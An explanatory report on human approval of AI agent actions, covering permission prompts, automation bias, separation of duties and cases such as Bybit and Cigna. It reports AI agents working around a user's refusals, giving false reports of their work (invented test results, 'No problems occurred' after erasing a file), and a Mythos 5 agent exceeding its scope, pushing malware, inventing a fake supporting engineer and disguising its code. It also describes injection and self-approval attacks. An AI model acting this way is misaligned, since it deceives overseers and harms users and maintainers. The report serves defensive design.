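Refusing a request may not stop the action either. One interviewee, debugging with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, refused several requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent may legitimately try another method after a refusal, and the interviewee could not tell whether it had done that or bypassed the refusals. Counts of refused prompts, including those in the experiments above, don't measure how often the agent then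 achieves the same result another way.

### When the AI proposes a judgement

Doctors who consult an AI get a suggestion, such as a diagnosis, and decide for themselves. They can also form their own view first, which people answering a permission prompt seldom do. Doctors should therefore find wrong proposals easier to resist.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical cases with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the model. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6 per cent of the time (plausible range 51 to 78 per cent).

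Supporting citations made physicians more willing to change their answers, whether or not the advice was right:

| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, advice was right: switched to the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right, advice was wrong: switched to the advice | 8% | 65% |

Physicians were about four times as likely to switch to correct advice as to wrong advice when the advice had no citation, but the two rates were much closer when it had one. The citations made the advice more persuasive but not much easier to judge. Answers with and without citations may also have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the case.

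Physicians trained in the use of AI were still misled by its errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports the results. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases, and about 70 per cent did. Those whose version of the advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice.

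An older experiment with mammograms found larger effects. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 images with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

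In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent, and corrected a mistake of their own in another 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7 per cent is not comparable with the physicians' results, although it looks more reassuring, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. The rate of giving in to wrong advice must have been higher.

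All these experiments included enough wrong advice to measure its effect, but a good system rarely gives wrong advice. One example is an AI that helps pharmacists check that the pills in a bottle match the label. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* reports that error rates at this stage can exceed 1 per cent and that recent image-recognition models are more than 98 per cent accurate. Suppose 1 bottle in 100 is wrong and an AI judges 98 per cent of both right and wrong bottles correctly. Among 10,000 bottles, it would flag 98 of the 100 wrong ones and 198 right ones, so a pharmacist who investigated every flag would find nothing wrong two times out of three. The AI would pass the other 2 wrong bottles. A pharmacist checking 400 bottles a day would therefore see a wrong bottle that the AI had approved about once every 12 working days.

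## What does an approver need to see?

An approver needs to see the exact action that will run, what it will change, and any limits the user set. The proposer often writes part of what the approver reads, so some of this information must come from a source the proposer can't alter. A bank's checker reads what the clerk typed but can compare it with the invoice. Someone answering an AI agent's permission prompt may have only a command and the agent's description of it.

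### What agents report about their own work

That description may be least useful when something has gone wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* looked at how agents reacted in the reports that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the researchers could tell how the agent reacted, 68 per cent of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21 per cent recognised the harm, and 11 per cent made false claims, such as inventing test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Because these reports cover only harm and attacks, they don't measure how often agents misdescribe ordinary work. They also go back to February 2024, and newer agents may do better.

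Approvers can miss errors even when they are shown every step the agent took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people missed errors when a display listed and summarised an agent's steps. The full list was too long to read, and the summaries could hide mistakes. The researchers designed a new display that checked the agent's work against a list of requirements. It raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong, and the researchers suspect that its column of green tick marks contributed.

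People can also gather the wrong evidence themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks. For example, checking that an invoicing program starts up doesn't show whether it calculates tax correctly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review, so a generic check may often be the only one.

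### An approved recipient and a forbidden file

Even an accurate description of the action is sometimes not enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to email report.csv to the auditor.

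Everything in this request looks right. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The problem is the file's contents, which the agent put there several steps earlier. To notice it, the approver has to connect what the user allowed, what the agent copied, and what it is about to send.

The researchers call this a cumulative violation. A local violation is visible in the request itself, as when an agent proposes to email someone the user has told it not to contact. A prompt that highlights the recipient's address would help an approver catch that local violation, but not a cumulative one.

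They propose a screen that follows four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the actual tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of what the agent did and not from its own description.
- State the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one place.
- Link each claim to the recorded events behind it, and show any gaps in the evidence as gaps.

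For the auditor's email, the screen would show the user's restriction at the top and this statement directly above the buttons: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The approver would have to work out that the email breaks the restriction. The wording could be clearer, since a file of totals is also built from raw rows. An approver would need to know that the file contains the rows themselves.

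The first principle requires the user to have stated a restriction. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions. In six, users write the rules in ordinary language, which a screen could show word for word. Five others predict the rules from context, such as the user's request, so the approver would compare the action with the software's guess.

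### Four screens, 960 decisions

The auditor example comes from a study that tested how much each kind of information helps. The study recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing. Six of the requests were sound and six broke the user's restrictions. Some came at the end of a task with as many as 12 steps.

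| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
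| The same facts as the log, arranged around a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell at every step, and the total fall of about 31 percentage points is probably too large to be due to chance. Most of the fall came from giving people more facts. The last screen organised the same evidence better without adding facts, so that the researchers could measure the effect of organisation separately.

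That last gain is uncertain. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the stated consequence and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the gap was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The time saved compared with the log was slightly more certain. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen, so one sentence may be too short to explain them.

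The better screens also had drawbacks. The false alarm rate rose from 8.3 per cent with the simplest screen to 14.2 per cent with the one that stated a consequence, and the median decision took twice as long. Participants rated both detailed screens as much more demanding than the simplest one.

Whether the consequence screen is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe requests are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, reviewers make errors at the same rates as in the study, and each decision takes the median time. Compared with the plain prompt, the consequence screen would stop about 3 more unsafe requests, block about 58 more sound ones and take nearly 5 more hours of reviewers' time. A company might accept this trade-off for bank transfers but not for routine file edits. Reviewers would probably also miss a larger share of unsafe requests than in the study, just as searchers in Wolfe's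 experiments missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

### Who checks the stated consequence?

In the user study, every stated consequence was correct. A working system needs software that can produce these statements, and an approver who trusts them may be less careful when one is wrong.

The researchers' version records each tool call and its effects without relying on the agent's account. When the agent writes a file, the software attaches the history of everything that went into it. Before an important action, the software compares that history with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

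The software was tested with two small open models. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. When it could block actions without asking anyone, unsafe actions that went through fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent and from 58 to 7 on the other. Each agent also completed 4 fewer of 120 legitimate tasks.

The software recognised 69 of 80 cumulative violations when the record was complete, but only 51 when parts of it were missing. When the software was not told the user's restriction, it recognised only 30 and raised three times as many false alerts, so a generic warning about sensitive actions is a poor substitute for the restriction itself.

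The researchers suggest having the software block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person, listing the missing evidence. This would focus the approver's time on cases the software can't classify, but the approver would never see violations that the software wrongly marked as allowed. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice a wrong or incomplete consequence statement. Such a test would help show how dangerous those mistakes are.

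### What a command leaves out

Exact details help an approver only if they show what will happen. The amount and account number come close to describing a payment's effect, but a computer command may show very little about what it will do.

The 31 file-damage reports with unclear prompts include both long and short commands. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The permission prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the result. It also offered to stop asking about that type of editing command. The script changed only one word, so the prompt could have shown the affected line before and after the edit.

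A short command can do much more than its text shows. Suppose an agent asks to run "cargo build", a routine command for compiling a program. If an attacker has tampered with outside code that the program uses, the build could read the user's login key and change their settings. The prompt would show only "cargo build", so neither the user nor the agent would know what the command had done, however carefully they read it.

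Blocking dangerous commands by name has a similar weakness. A filter that stops the usual command for deleting files may allow dozens of other ways to delete them.

The researchers' system, YoloFS, instead shows people the changes after a command runs but before they become permanent. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area while the agent continues to work as if they were real. At the end, instead of having guessed what each command would do, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, renamed or deleted, and chooses whether to keep the changes.

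This matters because people often can't repair the damage later. Among the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome the researchers could determine, 40 per cent led to permanent loss and another 29 per cent took substantial effort to fix. A final review comes too late for some effects. Once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone, so YoloFS asks before allowing access to sensitive files.

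The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent thought the changes fit the task, so the user would have to spot them in the final list. On 112 routine tasks, the system matched the usual success rate while interrupting users less often. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the system covers only files. A person can review an email that an agent saves as a draft, but can't inspect the consequences of sending it until it has gone.

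### Three signers and one false screen

In February 2025, thieves stole more than 400,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit. The ether was in a wallet that required several people to approve a transaction, each with their own cryptographic key. Bybit required at least three signers, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. Schneier (2025), in *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency*, quotes an account in which Bybit blames an attack that "masked the signing interface".

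Bybit's signers approved an instruction that gave attackers control of one of its wallets, thinking it was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that all the signers saw the correct address on the screen and that the website was genuine.

Investigators traced the deception to the wallet software provider. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that someone had apparently altered the provider's web page two days before the theft. The altered page misrepresented transactions only from certain accounts, including Bybit's, so other customers probably saw nothing unusual.

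All the signers relied on the same page, so a fourth signer would probably have approved the transaction too. Citibank's approvers also misunderstood their payment screen in the same way, although nobody had tried to deceive them.

Each signer approved the transaction on a small device that stored their key and was separate from the web page. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports an expert's view that they signed without verifying the full details on that device. Checking the device could have helped only if it displayed the transaction in a form they could understand.

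### Tying the approval to the action

The signatures at Bybit were valid for the transaction that ran, but the signers saw a different one. A sound approval has to show approvers the action that will run and prevent any change to it between approval and execution.

An agent's permission prompt can misdescribe an action, or the action can change after approval. The agent might write "send the monthly summary" above a request that actually sends the full customer list. To prevent this, the surrounding software should build the display from the request itself. The approver might also check report.csv and allow the email, and the agent might then rewrite the file before sending it. The approval therefore has to cover the file's contents as well as its name.

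One common technique for catching changes made after approval uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. When the approver presses "allow", the software calculates a hash of the request and any attached files. It recalculates the hash just before execution and stops if the two differ. Changing a single digit of an account number would produce a different hash. GitHub's option to cancel an approval when the author adds new code serves the same purpose.

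*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* likewise recommends checking again if any details change after the review. It cites work by Yang Wang on "approval laundering", in which a coding agent's software executes a different action from the one the user approved.

An approval tied to a command's text is weaker than one tied to its effect. The text "cargo build" stays the same even if the outside code it uses changes between approval and execution. For commands like this, the software would have to fix the versions of the code involved, or hold the results for review as YoloFS does.

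### An agent that argued for its own proposal

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and invented people to support its case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating whether agents could break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, targeted real people and a real open-source project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent mistakenly believed infecting the project would help it reach the simulated target.

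The agent opened a pull request for a network scanning program called myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed that the change contained hidden malware and posted a warning. The agent replied under its false name that the code was harmless. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent also created a second account, supposedly that of a German-based engineer called Lena Brandt, which supported the change and pressed the maintainer to accept it.

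The second account claimed to have done its own review, so it looked like an independent check to anyone reading the discussion. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" whether he was wrongly accusing someone. In the double-checking simulation, experienced colleagues similarly talked some nurses out of correct suspicions.

Demir settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. Running the code was probably the stronger test, because no comment from the agent could change what that version of the code did. The maintainer agreed with him and rejected the change for security reasons.

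After Demir's warning, the agent also altered the code in its pull request to make it look harmless. A later reviewer who read only the current version could have concluded that Demir was mistaken. Approvers therefore need a record of earlier versions that the proposer can't erase, and they should be able to distinguish the proposer's arguments from facts the system recorded.

The situation was unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the task. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, nearly all of them by Mythos 5. It does not know how far the agent understood that the people were real. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success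 was "narrow" in several cases.

We can't tell from one refusal how often such persuasion would work. The maintainer had help from a stranger who happened to look closely, whereas the XZ Utils volunteer eventually shared control of the project under pressure from accounts that may also have been fake.

In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, the chief information and security officer of the financial technology company Infineo, says overwhelmed reviewers are a bigger threat than manipulated ones. This may be true for most organisations. Infineo's AI tools can produce dozens of pull requests a day, and Garcia is building other agents to sort them and suggest questions for the human reviewer to ask or people to call. A specific question may focus a tired reviewer's attention, but the reviewer is again relying on an agent's account and needs a quick way to check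 it against the code.

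## Who counts as a separate and accountable approver?

Someone who instructs an AI agent and then approves its action can catch the agent's mistakes but is poorly placed to catch their own. GitHub treats this person as an author of the work, so their approval doesn't count towards the approvals a project requires. Approval by another agent has a similar weakness, because one party may control both agents. Even a separate human approver adds little if the organisation only wants a name on the decision. Former employees of the US health insurer Cigna describe the work of its doctors this way.

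### Approving a payment you asked for

Suppose the employee who told the agent to pay the $48,200 invoice also answers the permission prompt. The employee could reasonably count as a second party, because the agent read the invoice, picked out the account number and wrote the request. If the agent misread a digit, the employee did not make that error and has no reason to defend it.

But the employee made the earlier decision to pay. If they confused two suppliers, or forgot that the company paid this invoice last week, the agent will carry out the mistake accurately. The prompt will match what the employee had in mind, so they will probably approve it.

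| What went wrong | If the requester approves | If a colleague approves |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the account number | Can catch it by comparing the prompt with the invoice | Can catch it in the same way |
| The agent added two payments that nobody asked for | Knows what they asked for, so can catch it | May assume the requester wanted them |
| The requester forgot that the company had already paid | Likely to miss it | Can catch it in the payment records |
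| The requester invented the supplier | Will approve it | Can catch it by checking that the supplier exists |

The requester can judge overreach better than the colleague, because overreach depends on what the user wanted and the requester knows that best. The two are most useful if the requester checks the action against the request and the colleague checks the request against evidence the requester did not supply.

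Whether an approver must be both separate and accountable depends on whose money is at risk. Someone who asks an agent to book their own holiday has nobody to defraud, like the owner Fama and Jensen describe. An employee spending the company's money could defraud the company.

Software that only compares user IDs can easily miss that one person is both maker and approver. If a company gives an AI agent its own ID, an employee can tell the agent to enter a payment and then approve it themselves. The bank's platform will record two users, just as it does when one clerk has two logins. To prevent this, the platform would have to record who instructed the agent and treat that person as the maker.

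There is little direct evidence on how much approval by a colleague would add. Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants all approved actions in sessions they were running themselves, so neither experiment shows whether someone else would have refused more actions.

### GitHub's rule for Copilot

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent takes a task from a developer, writes the code and opens a pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that developer's approval does not count towards the number a repository requires, and another reviewer must approve before the code can merge. *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, published by GitHub's owner, Microsoft, explains that the rule is meant to ensure an independent review.

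In July 2025, GitHub did not let the person who assigned the task approve the pull request. By May 2026, GitHub let them approve it but did not count the approval. This let requesters record that they had looked at the code, while still requiring someone else to approve it. Since June 2026, GitHub's automatically generated release notes have also named the requester alongside Copilot (*Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026).

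The rule matters only where a repository requires approvals. It does not require the requester to read the code, so with one required approval, a colleague can be the only human who looks at the change. SLSA's two-party review is stricter, but a project that counts the requester as one of the two trusted reviewers would need to ensure that the requester had also read the final version.

### When one agent approves another

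In September 2026, GitHub began letting software give the approval that the requester can't. Administrators can allow Copilot code review, a feature that comments on pull requests, to submit an approval that counts towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default and in public preview. New code cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's, and administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve.

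A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests that Copilot cloud agent opens. GitHub's announcements don't make clear whether Copilot's approval can count for code that Copilot's own agent wrote. If it can, a developer on a project that requires one approval could ask Copilot for a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without involving another person. The rule against counting the developer's own approval would then provide very little protection.

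A pull request's author may also influence Copilot's review, because Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions before merging them. A malicious author could add harmful code and, in the same pull request, tell Copilot to ignore the folder that contains it. A human reviewer might notice the altered instructions, and an administrator could bar Copilot from approving changes to the instruction files.

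Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, quotes an industry warning that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Suppose a payment agent is not authorized to release money, but a second agent is. The payment agent sends the second agent a request with a note that the finance manager has agreed. If the second agent relies on the note, the log will contain two identities, but one agent supplied the request, the reason and the evidence. The same thing can happen without deception by the first agent if hidden text in the invoice misleads both agents.

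Two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes. A second review can still help, and by default GitHub has Copilot code review check the cloud agent's code before the agent finishes its pull request. An organisation could estimate how much the second review helps by planting errors and applying Yang and Park's formula. Giving the agents different names doesn't make them separate approvers. Separation also depends on who can change the approver's instructions, evidence and permissions.

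### Enforcing separation in software

One way to enforce separation is to tell an agent to ask before doing anything dangerous. When Jing tested this with three language models, they let through 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations. One model treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation and allowed all of them.

Jing's alternative puts four roles between the agent's decisions and the computer. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor runs it only if the gate approves it, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate is an ordinary program, not a language model, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Jing tested the design on 313 cases, including normal work, dangerous commands, disguised commands and attempts to misuse an earlier approval.

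| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 98.3% |
| Policy gate and other checks, without a sandbox | 30.8% |
| The same checks with a sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. It stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other checks, so separating roles accounts for only part of the benefit.

The full system also blocked 11.1 per cent of legitimate tasks. If 10 in every 1,000 actions were attacks and these rates held, it would let through about 1 attack instead of 10 and block about 110 legitimate actions. That may be acceptable on a server that holds customer records, but few programmers would tolerate it all day.

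Testing also showed that the system at one stage blocked only 77.8 per cent of an agent's attempts to reuse an old approval for a new action. It blocked them all once each approval became valid for a single use. The log also lost records without warning, about 10 per cent of them when two processes wrote to it at the same time and 31 per cent with eight processes. An organisation with a log like that could not reliably establish who had approved what.

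Jing is an independent researcher who built both the system and the test, and most of the sandbox results come from a simulation. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, the overall success rate was similar, but many individual results differed. The experiment also excluded colluding agents.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system with a broader rule that nobody who can author an effect may also authorise it. For example, an agent may edit a file of build commands, but only a human can clear the file for use, and any later edit cancels the clearance. An agent can pass some of its permissions to agents it creates, but can't give itself more. When an agent proposes a risky action, a second model with no tools reviews the proposal. If the agent and the reviewer can't find a safer way, a human decides.

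The researchers wrote the system in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and proved that the running code follows several of these rules. One proof shows that no agent grants itself permissions. Such a proof can guarantee that a review takes place, but it can't show that the reviewing model has good judgement. Each guarantee also rests on assumptions, which the researchers list.

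Separation can fail in the documents an approver relies on as well as in the proposal. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, imagine an agent that approves a vendor using a risk threshold that the company replaced a year earlier. Their system keeps company documents in a store where authors write new versions, reviewers approve them, and agents read only published ones. A separation-of-duties rule is meant to stop authors from publishing their own versions. Without such a rule, an employee could raise the spending limit in a policy document and then let an agent approve a payment under the new limit. The system is not designed to control how agents use what they read, so a company would need other controls for the payment.

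### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act (2024) applies a two-person rule to remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on CCTV with a database of wanted people. The organisation using the system may not act on a match proposed by the software until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

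The requirement does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face check at an office door. EU or national law can also waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police and border forces are probably among the main users of this technology, so this exception could be large.

The recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the Act, allow the person operating the system to be one of the two verifiers, so an officer who chose which photograph to search for could also confirm the match. They add that it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. Such a log can show that two people pressed a button at different times, but not that each compared the faces.

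Two careful people checking a face-recognition match might make the same mistake, because the software looks for the most similar faces in the database, so a wrong match is likely to be a lookalike. The second check would be more independent if it used other evidence, such as proof that the suspect was in another city that day.

Article 14(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. The amending law entered into force in July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027.

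### Who can be punished?

A second person can prevent fraud without ever noticing one, because the maker fears discovery. Suppose an employee could gain G from a false payment, the checker would notice it with probability p, and discovery would cost the employee S in lost earnings, reputation and perhaps liberty. An employee who weighs only these amounts will stay honest if:

pS > G

If a person would gain $48,200 from a fraud (G) and lose earnings and liberty worth $1 million if caught (S), a checker who notices only one fraud in ten is enough to deter them, because the expected loss is $100,000. An AI agent has no earnings or liberty to lose, so S is zero and there is no such threat. The same checker then stops only the one bad proposal in ten that they notice.

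Real employees don't calculate this neatly, and punishment does less to prevent honest mistakes. After an incident, a company can withdraw an agent's permissions, and developers can train the model against the behaviour. These steps may improve later proposals, but the agent has no career at stake in the current one. The agent that invented a German engineer to defend its malicious code did not face the risks a human contributor would have faced.

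When an approved action causes harm, the approver is the most visible person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators believed the valve was shut and reduced the emergency cooling. Much of the blame fell on them, although the panel's designers had helped cause the mistake.

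In Aghion and Tirole's model, approvers check proposals more carefully when they bear the loss from a bad one, which is an argument for holding them responsible. But this works only if more care would reveal the problem. Bybit's signers could not have found the fraud by studying the false web page for longer, and a programmer can't learn what "cargo build" will do by rereading the command. Blame can also make approvers too cautious, since an employer that punishes bad approvals but ignores bad refusals gives them a reason to refuse anything unfamiliar.

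Responsibility also extends to whoever decides how many proposals an approver must handle, what the screen shows, and whether a refusal counts against the approver. These people usually don't sign anything, so their names won't appear in a log of approvals.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were signing denials that a computer had prepared. Laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system ("procedure to diagnosis") compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions Cigna would cover it for. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the system flagged the claim, and one of the doctors Cigna employed as medical directors signed the denial. In effect, the software was the maker and the doctor was the checker, though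 the action awaiting approval was a refusal to pay.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50, and former employees said medical directors did not see patient records. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

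Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He said reviewing them would mean hiring many more medical directors. At two minutes per claim, 300,000 claims would take 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months.

Former Cigna executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim. Signing in bulk reduced the doctor's review to a formality and removed that cost, so Cigna could profitably deny claims too small to be worth reviewing. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, Cigna estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.

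The published documents don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Some mismatches may have been good reasons not to pay. Appeals can't settle the question, because Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to detect one. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This is a single case, but the reviewer who changed the outcome had the patient's record and did not work for Cigna.

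Cigna said that ProPublica's reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers. It has also accused the media of factual errors and "gross mischaracterizations". Cigna told ProPublica that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that nobody is denied care because reviews take place after treatment. In a press release, Cigna (2023) said it uses the process for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. These replies may be accurate about what PxDx does when a claim matches the list, but they do not explain how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds.

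Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of denying claims in bulk "without meaningful medical review". Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case in March 2025 but let the rest go ahead. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), he found that none of the six named plaintiffs had alleged enough to support a claim for denial of benefits, but he let them try again.

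The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. It had two named plaintiffs, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to argue that they should represent a larger class of patients. The trial is set for 30 November 2027, so neither side's account has been tested at trial. A similar class action against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

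Elish's idea only partly fits these doctors. Cigna chose the list, the batch process and the scorecards, and the doctors' names went on the letters. But the doctors had medical training and, by their former colleagues' accounts, knew they were signing denials for patients whose files they had not opened. The company and the doctors can share responsibility for that, and blaming only the doctors would leave the process unchanged.

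### Requiring evidence that oversight works

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to supervise government algorithms. Green argues that research gives little reason to think people can supervise them as the policies expect. A human signature can also make a faulty algorithm look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

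Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

He was writing about governments, but a company could apply the first part to itself. An insurer could give doctors 500 randomly chosen signed denials, with the full patient records, and count how many they would reverse. If they would reverse 50, the insurer would know that about one signed denial in ten was wrong, which it could not learn from a 5 per cent appeal rate.

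This approach has drawbacks. A trial before launch delays useful systems as well as harmful ones, and approvers who do well in a trial may become less careful after a year of correct proposals, so the insurer would need to repeat the test. A weak human check may also be better than none, since a patient can at least name someone in an appeal. Green's proposal allows for that, but an organisation that couldn't show its approvers catch errors would in effect have to defend its software as if nobody were checking it.

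## Which AI actions should wait for a person?

An AI agent's action should wait for a person when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, provided such requests are rare enough for the person to examine each one. Many companies that build or host agents now accept some version of this principle, but they disagree about how to identify those actions. Amazon's cloud division recommends fixed rules, while Anthropic uses a language model to judge each action and consults the user only after repeated blocks. At the error rates Anthropic reports, such a filter could cut 10,000 approval requests to about 48, but 17 per cent of the dangerous actions would run without anyone seeing them.

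### Every action, or only the risky ones

The simplest policy is to ask a person to approve every action. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, does this in its restricted mode, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Nobody has to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, but one person's attention is split among all the requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary guards for the same coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. Someone with half an hour a day could spend six minutes on each of the five, but less than four seconds on each of the 500.

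Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, advises customers to match the approval to the risk. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests this starting point:

| Type of action | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Reading data | None |
| Low-risk changes | One reviewer |
| Financial transactions, deleting data, messages to outsiders | Stricter approval, such as several reviewers or a separate channel |

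Deciding which AI actions need a person's approval resembles setting a bank's approval thresholds, except that the type of action matters as well as the amount. The software should also consider the circumstances, such as an unusual time of day or a sudden burst of requests. If nobody answers in time, the software should normally block the action.

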